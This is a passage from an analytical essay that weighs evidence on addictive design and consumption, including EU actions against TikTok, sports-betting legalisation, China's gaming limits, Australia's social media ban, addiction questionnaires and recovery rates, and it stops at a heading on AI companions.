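The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Regulators enforcing it don't need to separate design from content or prove that a platform harmed a particular person. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced its risks. It thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought the app's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss, which fits the 1.5-minute result in the Kentucky complaint, and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

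The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendations. It based its view on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with experts, but its announcement doesn't estimate how much any feature adds to use. Night-time use is a sensible warning sign, since Ahmed and colleagues found that people regretted late sessions more. How often people open an app is a weaker sign, because someone who checks for messages from her children 40 times a day may be happy doing so.

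In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026). In November it returned to TikTok with a preliminary finding against the "For You" feed, objecting to "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026).

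*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) lists the changes that the Commission wants. TikTok would have to give more weight to users' stated preferences, make its controls easier to find, and stop using viewing time to choose what to recommend. The last change would address Kleinberg and colleagues' objection to ranking by viewing time, but it would also lose useful information, since people often finish a video because they like it.

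TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to the controls it already gives users, such as a "not interested" button. The Commission considers such measures ineffective. TikTok can still respond before a final decision, and a fine could reach 6% of annual turnover. According to Stokel-Walker, its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. A final decision against TikTok would mean only that the company had not assessed or reduced the risks well enough. The Commission could reach that decision without anyone measuring how much of their viewing people would rather have avoided.

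## Natural experiments and usage data across whole populations

Natural experiments can include people who would never sue a company or let researchers track their phones, because a law or product launch changes access for almost everyone in one place. Suppose 20% of students report depression at each of two colleges, and one college then gets a new website. A year later, the figure is 24% at that college and 21% at the other. The rise at the second college suggests that one point of the first college's rise would have happened anyway, so the website's estimated effect is three points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It works only if both colleges would have changed by the same amount without the website.

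### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines these dates with a long-running survey of students' health. Mental health worsened at a college after Facebook arrived, and more students said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The average decline was about 0.085 standard deviations, close to the size of the improvement that Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to leave Facebook in 2018. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports that students became 20% more likely to suffer from anxiety, which would be a rise from five students in a hundred to six, for example.

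According to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), however, the Facebook of 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing, so infinite scroll and personalised ranking can't explain the result. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which doesn't require spending long on the site. Their study is good evidence that a popular product can make people slightly unhappier. It has little bearing on claim 2, because a student who spent only as long on the site as she intended could still have felt worse afterwards.

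### Sports betting moves to the phone

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had banned most sports betting outside Nevada, and 38 states have since legalised it on different dates. Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, used spending data and credit reports to measure the effects. Legalisation raised spending with bookmakers about tenfold and the share of people who made a deposit in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points. The share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.71%.

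That average is small because it includes everyone who never bet. If all the extra late payers were new bettors, the increase among new bettors was

0.31 / 0.031 = 10 percentage points

so about one new bettor in ten fell seriously behind on a debt because of betting. Among people under 40, the same kind of calculation gives 26 points, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Credit problems jump after betting is legalized, Fed study finds*.

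Goss and Mangrum present these as rough figures, and their results from state borders are a reason for caution. Betting apps check a phone's location, so people in a state without legal betting can drive across the border to bet. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the increase in spending was about 15% as large as in the legal states, but the increase in late payment was 58% as large. If the number of new bettors there was also about 15% as large, late payment among them must have risen by 39 points, which is hard to believe. Perhaps something else was pushing people near the borders into debt, or the estimate is noisy. Either would make the 10-point figure less reliable.

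Other estimates of the damage vary widely. In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio found that legal betting of any kind lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, while adding online betting where people could already bet in person lowered them by about 12. The second comparison is relevant to claim 3 because it mainly changes how easily people can bet. But a 12-point drop is hard to accept. If only 3.1% of people became active bettors, and betting affected nobody else's score, those bettors would have lost an average of nearly 390 points on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Goss and Mangrum found that the median score fell by about 1 point.

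Estimates for bankruptcy are just as unsettled, though researchers agree much more about the direction of the effect than about its size. In a working paper covered by UCLA Anderson Review, Hollenbeck's team estimated an increase of 25–30%. The Spokesman-Review cites a 10% increase from a later paper that used the University of California's credit data.

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) used the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households to trace where betting money came from. After legalisation, net deposits into investment accounts fell by about 14%, and each dollar put into betting apps replaced nearly a dollar of investment. People did not cut back on lottery tickets or online poker. Among financially stretched households, credit card debt rose by $368, or about 8%, relative to other households.

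Bettors in this sample deposited an average of $180 a quarter. Fortune (2026), citing New York Fed research, reports a much higher average of $1,250 a quarter in 2025, up from $500 five years earlier. Part of the gap probably exists because Baker and colleagues averaged over every household that had ever bet after legalisation, including quarters when it deposited nothing.

None of these researchers asked bettors how much they had planned to spend. Still, few people plan to fall three months behind on a car loan, so the results are reasonable indirect evidence for claim 2 among a minority. They support claim 4 less well, because bookmakers made gambling available on almost any phone in a state, and the great majority of people still deposited nothing in a typical quarter. That could change, since Fortune reports that nearly half of American men aged 18 to 49 now have a betting account.

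### China's limits on gaming

Governments have also restricted access. In November 2019, China limited people under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021, it cut the limit to one hour a day, and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed seven billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 playtime limits to 11 weeks after. All the games used Unity, a common tool for building mobile games. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. On average, 0.77% of players' profiles met this definition before the limits and 0.88% afterwards. Heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Sweden and several other countries over the same weeks, so the limits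 probably didn't cause the increase.

This result is weaker evidence against the policy than it may seem, because the data contained no ages. Tencent, a very large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in Zendle and colleagues' data, a law that stopped all of them from playing heavily would have lowered the figure from 0.77% to 0.72%, a smaller change than ordinarily occurred between many pairs of weeks. Minors' share may have been higher before the limits, but a drop in heavy play among children could still have barely shown in the data. Unity games also come mostly from small developers, who may have ignored the rules or attracted children whom the large companies had shut out.

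Surveys that record age suggest that the 2021 limits did reduce play. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* compared high-school students under 18 with slightly older ones before and after the change. The younger students' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the older students', with no measurable gain in studying, grades or health. Each survey had fewer than a thousand students, so Wang could have missed modest gains.

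Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. Daily gaming fell from 60 minutes to 44, and the researchers put compliance at 93.6%. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the law allowed about three. The figure may include offline games, which could explain the difference. Evasion could also explain it. Wang cites reports from parents and students indicating that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts.

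### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator's report, *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026), followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and surveyed one parent of each.

| Share of children or parents | Before the ban | Three months after |
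|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

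Most children who kept an account did not have to get around an age check. Half said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said that it had estimated their age wrongly. In addition, 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Children can also view some platforms without logging in, or use a parent's account.

Other early surveys also found that the ban has had a limited effect. In the regulator's survey of 898 parents in January and February, cited by Howell (2026), the share of children with accounts fell from just under half to 31.3%. According to SBS, about seven in ten children who had used Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had an account. eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) describes a separate evaluation that found little change in teenagers' scrolling.

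The regulator's evaluation had no comparison group in another country. The children were about four months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the fall may understate the ban's effect. But some children may have hidden an account from the researchers.

So far the ban has mostly tested whether companies check ages, so it is poor evidence of whether children can do without social media. Its effect on attitudes may matter more. If some children stay on an app only because everyone else is there, as in the collective traps that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, believing that fewer classmates use it makes leaving easier. But children also reported using messaging apps and video games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The ban may therefore shift some of their time to other screen use,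 as happened when adults left Instagram for an experiment.

### How much depends on the heaviest users

Averages also hide how unevenly people use these products. Zendle and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation for games. Before the 2019 limits, the average profile played 1.64 hours a week. Heavy players, 0.77% of profiles, each played at least 24 hours. They therefore accounted for at least

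0.0077 × 24 / 1.64 ≈ 11%

of all playing time. The true share is higher, because many of them played for longer than the minimum.

Spending is much more concentrated among a few users than time is. In a study of more than 700,000 American online gamblers, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024, the 3% who lost the most supplied almost half of the operators' net revenue. James Close and colleagues (2021) found that, among 7,767 buyers of loot boxes in video games, the top 5% accounted for about half of the spending.

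An invented betting company shows what this does to a business. It has 1,000 customers and monthly costs of $30,000.

| Customers | Number | Monthly loss per person | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | $10 | $9,000 | 25% |
| Regular | 90 | $100 | $9,000 | 25% |
| Heaviest | 10 | $1,800 | $18,000 | 50% |

The company has monthly revenue of $36,000 and a profit of $6,000. If a regulator caps each customer's losses at $500 a month, 990 customers are unaffected, but revenue falls to $23,000 and the company loses $7,000 a month. It would need 1,300 more casual customers to replace the missing $13,000. So even when almost all customers enjoy a product within their means, the company can be unable to afford to protect the other 1%.

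Companies that sell advertising in a feed have a weaker version of this incentive, because a day has only 24 hours. Someone who scrolls for eight hours sees perhaps eight times as many advertisements as someone who scrolls for one, whereas the heaviest bettor in the example is worth 180 casual ones. These companies therefore have more to gain from a few extra minutes of everyone's time than from a small number of very heavy users.

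High spending alone doesn't prove that anyone has lost control, because the heaviest bettors might be rich people who can easily afford it. Close and colleagues found that the biggest spenders on loot boxes did not earn noticeably more than others, but that roughly a third of them were problem gamblers. Showing this required data on income and gambling problems as well as spending.

### An addiction model fitted to video logs

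Short-video companies hold enormous records of what people watch. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried to find addiction in such records using a model related to Becker and Murphy's. They analysed about a million views by 10,000 volunteers on one app, and the records of 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. In their model,

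value of a video = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a weighted total of the time spent on earlier videos in the same session. The number a is the initial appeal of watching, and b is how quickly that appeal wears off. The number w is what Xu and colleagues call addiction. If it is positive, having watched more already makes further watching more valuable.

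In both sets of viewing data, w was positive. On average, the appeal of watching grew for 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 minutes in the other, then declined as people tired. In records from a shopping site, earlier browsing made almost no difference.

The weak point is the measure of "value". The records don't contain it, so Xu and colleagues added the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the person watched. A positive w therefore means that people click more, or finish more of each video, after they have been watching for a while. That would also happen without addiction if the app adapted to what they felt like watching that evening, or if people who were enjoying themselves stayed and the others left. People may also become more absorbed as they continue, as they do with a good novel, without being addicted.

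The model also resets T to zero after an hour's break, so it can't detect habits that form from one day to the next. The records don't include people's plans or regrets, so they can't reveal a self-control problem. Xu and colleagues measured momentum within a session, which is only loosely related to addiction in the economic sense.

They also report that young people are more prone to addiction. But the figures for young, middle-aged and old users (35.9%, 34.1% and 30.0%) add up to 100%, so these seem to be each age group's share of the "addicted" users, not the risk at each age. Those shares depend on how many people of each age use the app.

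Xu and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to show people a wider mixture of videos. In a simulation, this moved the peak from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 minutes, but the simulated viewers were a language model trained to imitate users. A platform could easily run the experiment on real users. Xu and colleagues note that companies could instead use the same methods to keep adults watching over the long term without burning them out.

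### Obesity and appetite drugs

Claim 4 is about whole societies over decades, and food has the longest record. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about 13% of American adults were obese in the early 1960s, 31% in 1999–2000 and 40% in 2021–2023. Cheap, energy-dense food is probably one of the main causes, since people ate much more of it in the feeding trials, though people also do less physical work than they did in 1960.

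The share of people who were obese roughly tripled, even though they had decades to change their habits, most of them knew the risks, and a large industry sold them diets. This is the best evidence that people do not always adapt by choice. It doesn't show that most people gave up what they valued for food, since someone can weigh more than they would like and still have the family, work and friends they want.

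Obesity in the United States may have started to fall because people can now buy drugs that reduce appetite. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a gut hormone that makes people feel full. In a trial published in 2021, people taking semaglutide lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2% on a placebo. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American adults who reported taking such injections to lose weight rose from 5.8% in early 2024 to 12.4% in 2025. The obesity rate, based on self-reported height and weight, fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025.

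The drugs could plausibly explain the whole 2.9-point fall if about one user in four dropped below the threshold for obesity. But Gallup's surveys can't prove this, and people tend to understate their weight. Many people stop taking the drugs because of the cost or side effects, and participants who stopped semaglutide after the 2021 trial regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year.

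Appetite drugs are still a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, which assumed that technology would strengthen temptation while restraint stayed the same. A weekly injection works rather like a commitment device, since a person decides once, at a calm moment, to be less hungry for the next seven days. No equivalent exists yet for people who want to be less interested in videos.

### Time on social media

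The time people spend on social media rose for most of the 2010s and then seems to have levelled off in many countries. In October 2025 the Financial Times published an analysis of surveys by the market research firm GWI, covering 250,000 people in more than 50 countries. Average use peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, to about two hours and 20 minutes a day. The decline was largest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users. In North America, however, use was still rising.

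In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who said they were online "almost constantly" rose from 24% in 2014–15 to 46% in 2022, and was still 46% in 2024.

These figures count against the forecast that use will keep rising as feeds improve, because feeds improved a good deal between 2022 and 2024. The fall is also hard to attribute to law, since it came before Australia's ban. People may have grown tired of social media or decided to use it less, but they may also have moved to streaming, games or chatbots, which the surveys did not count as social media. People are also poor at estimating their own use, and the two-year decline is short compared with the rise before it.

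### How smoking fell

Smoking fell much further, from 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 11% in 2023, according to CDC surveys. In a 1964 report, the Surgeon General told the public that smoking causes lung cancer, and many people quit or never started. Governments then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, raised taxes, and prohibited smoking at work and in restaurants. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so taxes alone can't explain the fall.

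As fewer people smoked, indoor bans became easier to pass, and the bans in turn discouraged smoking by making it less convenient and less normal. Something similar could happen with phones, and the change in Australian children's beliefs about their classmates may be an early sign. But smoking causes diseases that doctors can count, whereas the average measured harms of social media are small. Voters may never support restrictions as strict as those on tobacco, and it isn't clear from the present evidence that they should.

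The fall in smoking also took nearly 60 years, and the cigarette changed fairly little in that time. But use of a new product, the e-cigarette, grew quickly, from 4.5% of American adults in 2019 to 6.5% in 2023. Some of these users were smokers switching to something much less harmful, and others had never smoked.

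## Surveys and diagnoses: how many people lose control, and how many recover

Figures for smoking or screen time show how much a population consumes, but not how many people have lost control. To count those people, researchers need a definition of addiction, and the two main diagnostic manuals differ on which activities can be addictive. Gambling disorder is the only addiction in DSM-5, the American manual, that doesn't involve a drug. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual, also includes gaming disorder. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media addiction.

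### What the diagnoses require

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* requires that gambling cause significant impairment or distress and that the person show at least four of nine signs within 12 months. The signs include betting larger sums to get the same excitement, repeatedly failing to cut back, going back another day to recover losses, lying about gambling, and relying on other people for money. Two people can both qualify without sharing any of the signs.

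WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a shorter but less flexible definition of gaming disorder. A player must have impaired control over gaming, increasingly put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keep playing despite the harm. The pattern must also seriously damage family life, school, work or something equally important, normally for at least a year. Someone who plays 40 hours a week but passes his exams and sees his friends does not qualify.

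Gambling has the longest clinical history of the three. According to *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders*, earlier American manuals listed it among impulse-control problems. In 2013, DSM-5 moved it next to the drug addictions, on the grounds that it produces similar symptoms and activates similar reward systems in the brain. DSM-5 left internet gaming for further research. WHO included gaming in its own classification after consulting experts, partly because clinics in many countries were already treating people for it.

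The evidence on social media is newer and more limited. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* notes that even for better-studied behaviours, there is little rigorous long-term research on how long the problems last and how much they impair people. People could be addicted to social media even though it has no diagnosis of its own. Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that some social media use could fall under "other specified disorder due to addictive behaviors", an ICD-11 category for conditions without their own entry.

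### Scoring a questionnaire

Most surveys use a short questionnaire, and few involve a doctor. The most popular questionnaire for social media is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. Respondents rate how often six things have happened in the past year, each from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. Here are the answers of two invented students.

| How often in the past year the student has... | Anna | Ben |
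|---|---|---|
| thought a lot about social media or planned how to use it | 5 | 2 |
| felt an urge to use it more and more | 5 | 2 |
| used it to forget personal problems | 3 | 3 |
| tried to cut down and failed | 2 | 4 |
| become restless or troubled when not allowed to use it | 3 | 3 |
| used it so much that work or studies suffered | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **19** |

Whether Anna counts as addicted depends on which study's cut-off is used. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses a threshold of 18 for elevated risk, but notes that nobody has established a universally valid one. *Social media addiction*, a study of personality and attachment, uses 19, and *From Emotional (Dys)Regulation to Internet Addiction* gives 24 as the best cut-off for a possible clinical diagnosis. Anna's score meets the first two thresholds but not the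 third.

Ben is too, although social media is damaging his studies and hardly ever affects hers. Some researchers count items instead of adding up the scores, but this doesn't separate the two students either. Both score at least 3 on only four of the six items, which is enough under the looser counting rule, but the stricter rule requires all six.

### How the cut-off moves the numbers

Yerpude, Jogdand and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction*, gave the Bergen scale to students aged 18 to 25 in the Indian city of Chhindwara. With a cut-off of 24, 132 of 720 students (18.3%) counted as addicted. The average score was 19.4 (standard deviation 5.6), so if the scores followed a bell curve, more than half of the students would have counted as addicted with a cut-off of 19, and about 60% with a cut-off of 18.

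Yerpude and colleagues also cite rates of 17.7% among Indian medical students, 74.3% among Ugandan medical students and 76% among Indonesian nursing students. They suggest that culture, academic demands and internet access could explain the differences. These may contribute, but moving the cut-off by five or six points could produce a gap almost as large among the same students.

*Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021) combined 63 samples and found the same problem. Prevalence averaged 5% in studies with the strictest rules for classifying someone as addicted, 13% in those with intermediate rules and 25% in those with the loosest.

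Surveys of representative samples give lower figures than most surveys of students. The cut-off of 19 came from a survey of about 6,000 Hungarian adolescents, which classed 4.5% of them as at risk. According to *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents*, international surveys find problematic social media use in about one adolescent in ten, and at age 15 in 14% of girls and 8% of boys. There is no equally good figure for adults, although Facebook's own survey found problematic use in about 3% of its American users.

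*Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1% to 10% for gaming addiction. The lower end seems more likely for the general population. In 2017, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues published surveys of about 19,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and estimated that 0.3% to 1% might meet the criteria that DSM-5 proposes for further study. A 2021 meta-analysis by Matthew Stevens and colleagues put the worldwide rate at about 3%, or 2% in the studies with better sampling.

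None of these figures tests claim 2, that many people consume more than they themselves think best, because people can do that without being addicted. The figures are more useful for judging claim 4, the forecast that most people will give up what they value for consumption. If gaming disorder affects one or two people in a hundred after decades of increasingly absorbing games, things would have to change a great deal for the forecast to come true.

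### Turning enthusiasm into illness

Some addiction researchers think that even the lower figures include many healthy people. In *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) criticised a common way of identifying new addictions, in which a researcher decides that an activity might be addictive, rewrites the criteria for drug addiction to fit it, and finds some people who meet them. The method almost always finds such people, because anyone with a passion thinks about it often and wants more of it. Billieux and colleagues still supported research on behavioural addictions, but feared that dubious ones would discredit the whole field. They wanted researchers to study the psychological processes behind a behaviour instead of only counting symptoms.

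Satchell, Fido and colleagues made the criticism through parody in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took questions from scales of social media addiction, replaced "Facebook" and "social media" with "spending time with friends", and gave the resulting 37 items to 807 people. Of these, 69% counted as addicted to their friends under the looser scoring rule, but only five people (0.62%) did under the stricter one.

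The parody questionnaire also passed the usual tests for a new scale. People gave similar answers four weeks later, and those with higher scores spent more time with friends and took more risks. Such results show that a scale measures something consistently, but not that it measures an illness.

The 69% figure is high largely because the scoring counted "neither agree nor disagree" as a symptom. The strict rule is also much harder to meet with 37 items than with six. On a scale from 1 to 5, people averaged 3.3 on questions about thinking of their friends and wanting to see them, but only 2.4 on questions about friends disrupting the rest of their lives. Like Anna, many of them scored high because they were enthusiastic about their friends.

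Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, looked for the same pattern in 2,761 Spanish adolescents. Their statistical model fitted best when it treated the first two Bergen items, about preoccupation and wanting more, as separate from the other four. Adolescents who scored higher on the other four were more depressed, anxious and lonely. With those four held constant, adolescents who scored higher on the first two were less depressed, anxious and lonely. The two groups of items overlap, so part of this reversal may come from separating them statistically, and the result is not enough to conclude that preoccupation with social media protects anyone. Still, it is a good reason not to add all six scores together. Joël Billieux co-authored both this study and the 2016 paper that introduced the Bergen scale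 for social media.

### Habit instead of addiction

Another explanation for heavy use is that most of it is habit, in which a familiar cue triggers an action before the person considers whether it's worth doing. In a 2011 experiment, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they disliked it. When they watched videos in a meeting room instead, they ate less of the stale popcorn. The cinema had become a cue to eat popcorn, though they weren't addicted to it. A phone on the bedside table could be a similar cue.

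In 2025 Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared how addicted people feel with how many symptoms of addiction they have. In their first study, described by Nautilus, they surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. In the second study, people led to think of their use as an addiction felt less able to control it and blamed themselves more. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the researchers suggest that frequent talk of addiction in the media may contribute to people overestimating how addicted they are.

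The distinction matters in practice because moving an app off the home screen or charging the phone in another room can break a habit but is unlikely to cure a serious addiction. However, the 2% depends on the same kind of questionnaire and cut-off that the critics distrust. Calling scrolling a habit also doesn't show that people are happy with it. In Allcott and colleagues' field experiment, self-control problems accounted for an estimated 31% of use, partly because of habit. The habit explanation therefore counts against widespread clinical addiction but is compatible with claim 2.

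### The case for a diagnosis

Defenders of a diagnosis reply that poor questionnaires should be replaced with better ones. The ICD-11 criteria already exclude Anna, since social media has not seriously harmed any part of her life, and they might well include Ben. A recognised diagnosis can also help people get treatment. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may be the right word for the few people who can't stop despite significant impairment, but not for the vast majority. She adds that using the term only for those few strengthens the case for holding platforms responsible.

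A large study of American children provides evidence that the concept is useful. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,285 children for four years from an average age of 10. In the last three years, they answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. Nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from age 11.

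Children whose social media use became more addictive were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose addictive use stayed low. For those whose addictive use rose to a high peak, the ratio was 2.39. If 3 in 100 children in the low group showed suicidal behaviour, about 6 in 100 and 7 in 100 would do so in the other two groups. Total screen time at the start of the study made no difference. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues found that session length was a poor guide to regret.

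These results do not show that addictive use causes suicidal behaviour, as Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* acknowledges. A child who is already miserable may turn to a phone for relief. The social media questions were modelled on the Bergen scale, which counts using social media to forget personal problems as a symptom, so unhappiness could directly raise a child's addiction score. Some children may also have traits that lead to both problems. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025), which used data from the same long-running project, found that urgency, a form of impulsivity, at ages 9 to 10 predicted more screen time at 12 to 15. The impulsivity came before most of the screen use, so the screen use is unlikely to have caused it.

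The screen time result doesn't show that long hours in adolescence are harmless. Grund and Luciana describe screen use at ages 9 to 10 as minimal, and a child's hours at that age are a poor predictor of how much she will use social media at 14.

The differences in general mental health were modest too. Symptoms such as anxiety and sadness differed most between children with high and low addictive use of video games, by 2.03 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. A trial that treated addictive use in some children and compared their mental health with that of untreated children would be much better evidence of cause. John Mann, who co-wrote the study, has called for such trials, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. He says it isn't known whether children would need to give up screens completely or only use them less.

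### Soldiers who left heroin behind

Claim 4 also depends on whether people who lose control regain it. The best-known evidence comes from American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find. Lee Robins, who studied the spread of psychiatric disorders, interviewed several hundred men after they came home in 1971. About a third had tried heroin in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become addicted to opiates.

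Only 5% of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of their return, and only 12% did so at any time in the first three years, even though about half used heroin at least once after coming home. Most experts had expected these addictions to last.

The soldiers had advantages over most people with an addiction. They had left the place where they used heroin, as well as the boredom and danger of the war. At home the drug was expensive, weak and hard to get, and most people they knew disapproved of it. The army also tested soldiers' urine before they flew home and delayed those who failed, which gave them a strong reason to stop.

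For claim 4, the study is reassuring about what people can recover from and how many become addicted in the first place, since most soldiers did not become addicted even in Vietnam. It is less reassuring about phones, because people can't leave them behind the way the soldiers left Vietnam.

### How long addictions last

Surveys of the general population also find that most people recover. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large national survey of American adults to estimate how many people who become dependent on a substance eventually stop meeting the criteria for dependence.

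| Substance | Expected to recover at some point in life | Time until half have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 84% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 91% | 14 years |
| Cannabis | 97% | 6 years |
| Cocaine | 99% | 5 years |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the survey left out people who had died of their addiction or were in prison. Some people may also have relapsed later. But these problems can't explain most of the recoveries.

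People also recover from excessive behaviour. In 2006 Wendy Slutske reported on two American surveys in which 36% to 39% of people who had ever had a gambling disorder had no gambling problems in the previous year, although only 7% to 12% had ever sought treatment. *Natural course of behavioral addictions* followed about 4,000 adults in Ontario for five years and found that most who reported significant problems from activities such as video gaming, online chatting and shopping had them only temporarily. Short-lived problems can still be serious. For example, a teenager who games excessively for two years may not make up the schooling she missed.

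Recovery limits how many people can be addicted at one time. Suppose that each year a share n of unaffected people become addicted and a share r of addicted people recover. Leaving out births and deaths, the addicted share of the population eventually settles at

n / (n + r)

If half of addicted people recover within five years, as with cocaine, the recovery rate r is about 13% a year. For most of the population to be addicted at once, more than 13% of the people who aren't addicted would have to become addicted each year. If recovery is as slow as it is for nicotine, r is only about 2.6%, so just over 2.6% a year would be enough. Products that people are slow to quit could therefore affect more of the population than more dangerous products that people soon quit.

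### A choice or a brain disease

The psychologist Gene Heyman used recovery rates like these to argue, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), that addiction is not a chronic disease. He pointed out that most people with drug addictions stop by about the age of 30, usually without treatment, and often because of ordinary concerns such as children, money or a job. Such concerns can't stop a disease like Alzheimer's. In Heyman's account, addicts choose what seems best at each moment, but these choices add up to a life they would not have chosen as a whole. This is close to the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe for feeds. Heyman thought that doctors take a gloomier view of addiction because their patients are more likely to have other psychiatric disorders and less likely to recover.

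Alan Leshner, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, had made the opposite case in a 1997 article calling addiction a brain disease. Defenders of this view say that repeated drug use changes the brain circuits involved in reward and self-control, and that roughly half of the variation in people's risk is genetic. In 2021 Markus Heilig and colleagues replied to the argument from recovery, pointing out that people recover from many diseases without treatment and that surveys mix mild, short-lived cases with severe, recurring ones. They also argued that addiction can be a disease even if people with it respond to incentives, because the brain makes choices and a disease can distort them.

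Heyman seems right about the typical person in a survey, and Heilig and colleagues seem right about many patients in clinics. They disagree partly about the word "disease", since both sides accept that addicted people can respond to incentives and that some find it much harder to stop than others.

The brain-disease view gives little support to claim 4 as it stands, because it explains why a vulnerable minority lose control, not why most people would. A more powerful product could make more people vulnerable, but showing this would require separate evidence.

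Heyman's view implies that people will stop using something when the consequences become bad enough, but also that they may never stop if the harm each day is small. Cocaine users can soon lose a job or a marriage, whereas smokers can keep both for decades, which may be one reason nicotine addiction lasts so much longer. A feed resembles cigarettes in this respect, and it is also free. Heyman's theory suggests that mild overuse could become both common and lasting, while the severe kind that claim 4 predicts would drive many people to quit. Smoking is the nearest precedent. In 1965 slightly more than half of American men smoked, and most of them still had their jobs and families.

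## Studies of AI companions and AI-generated feeds

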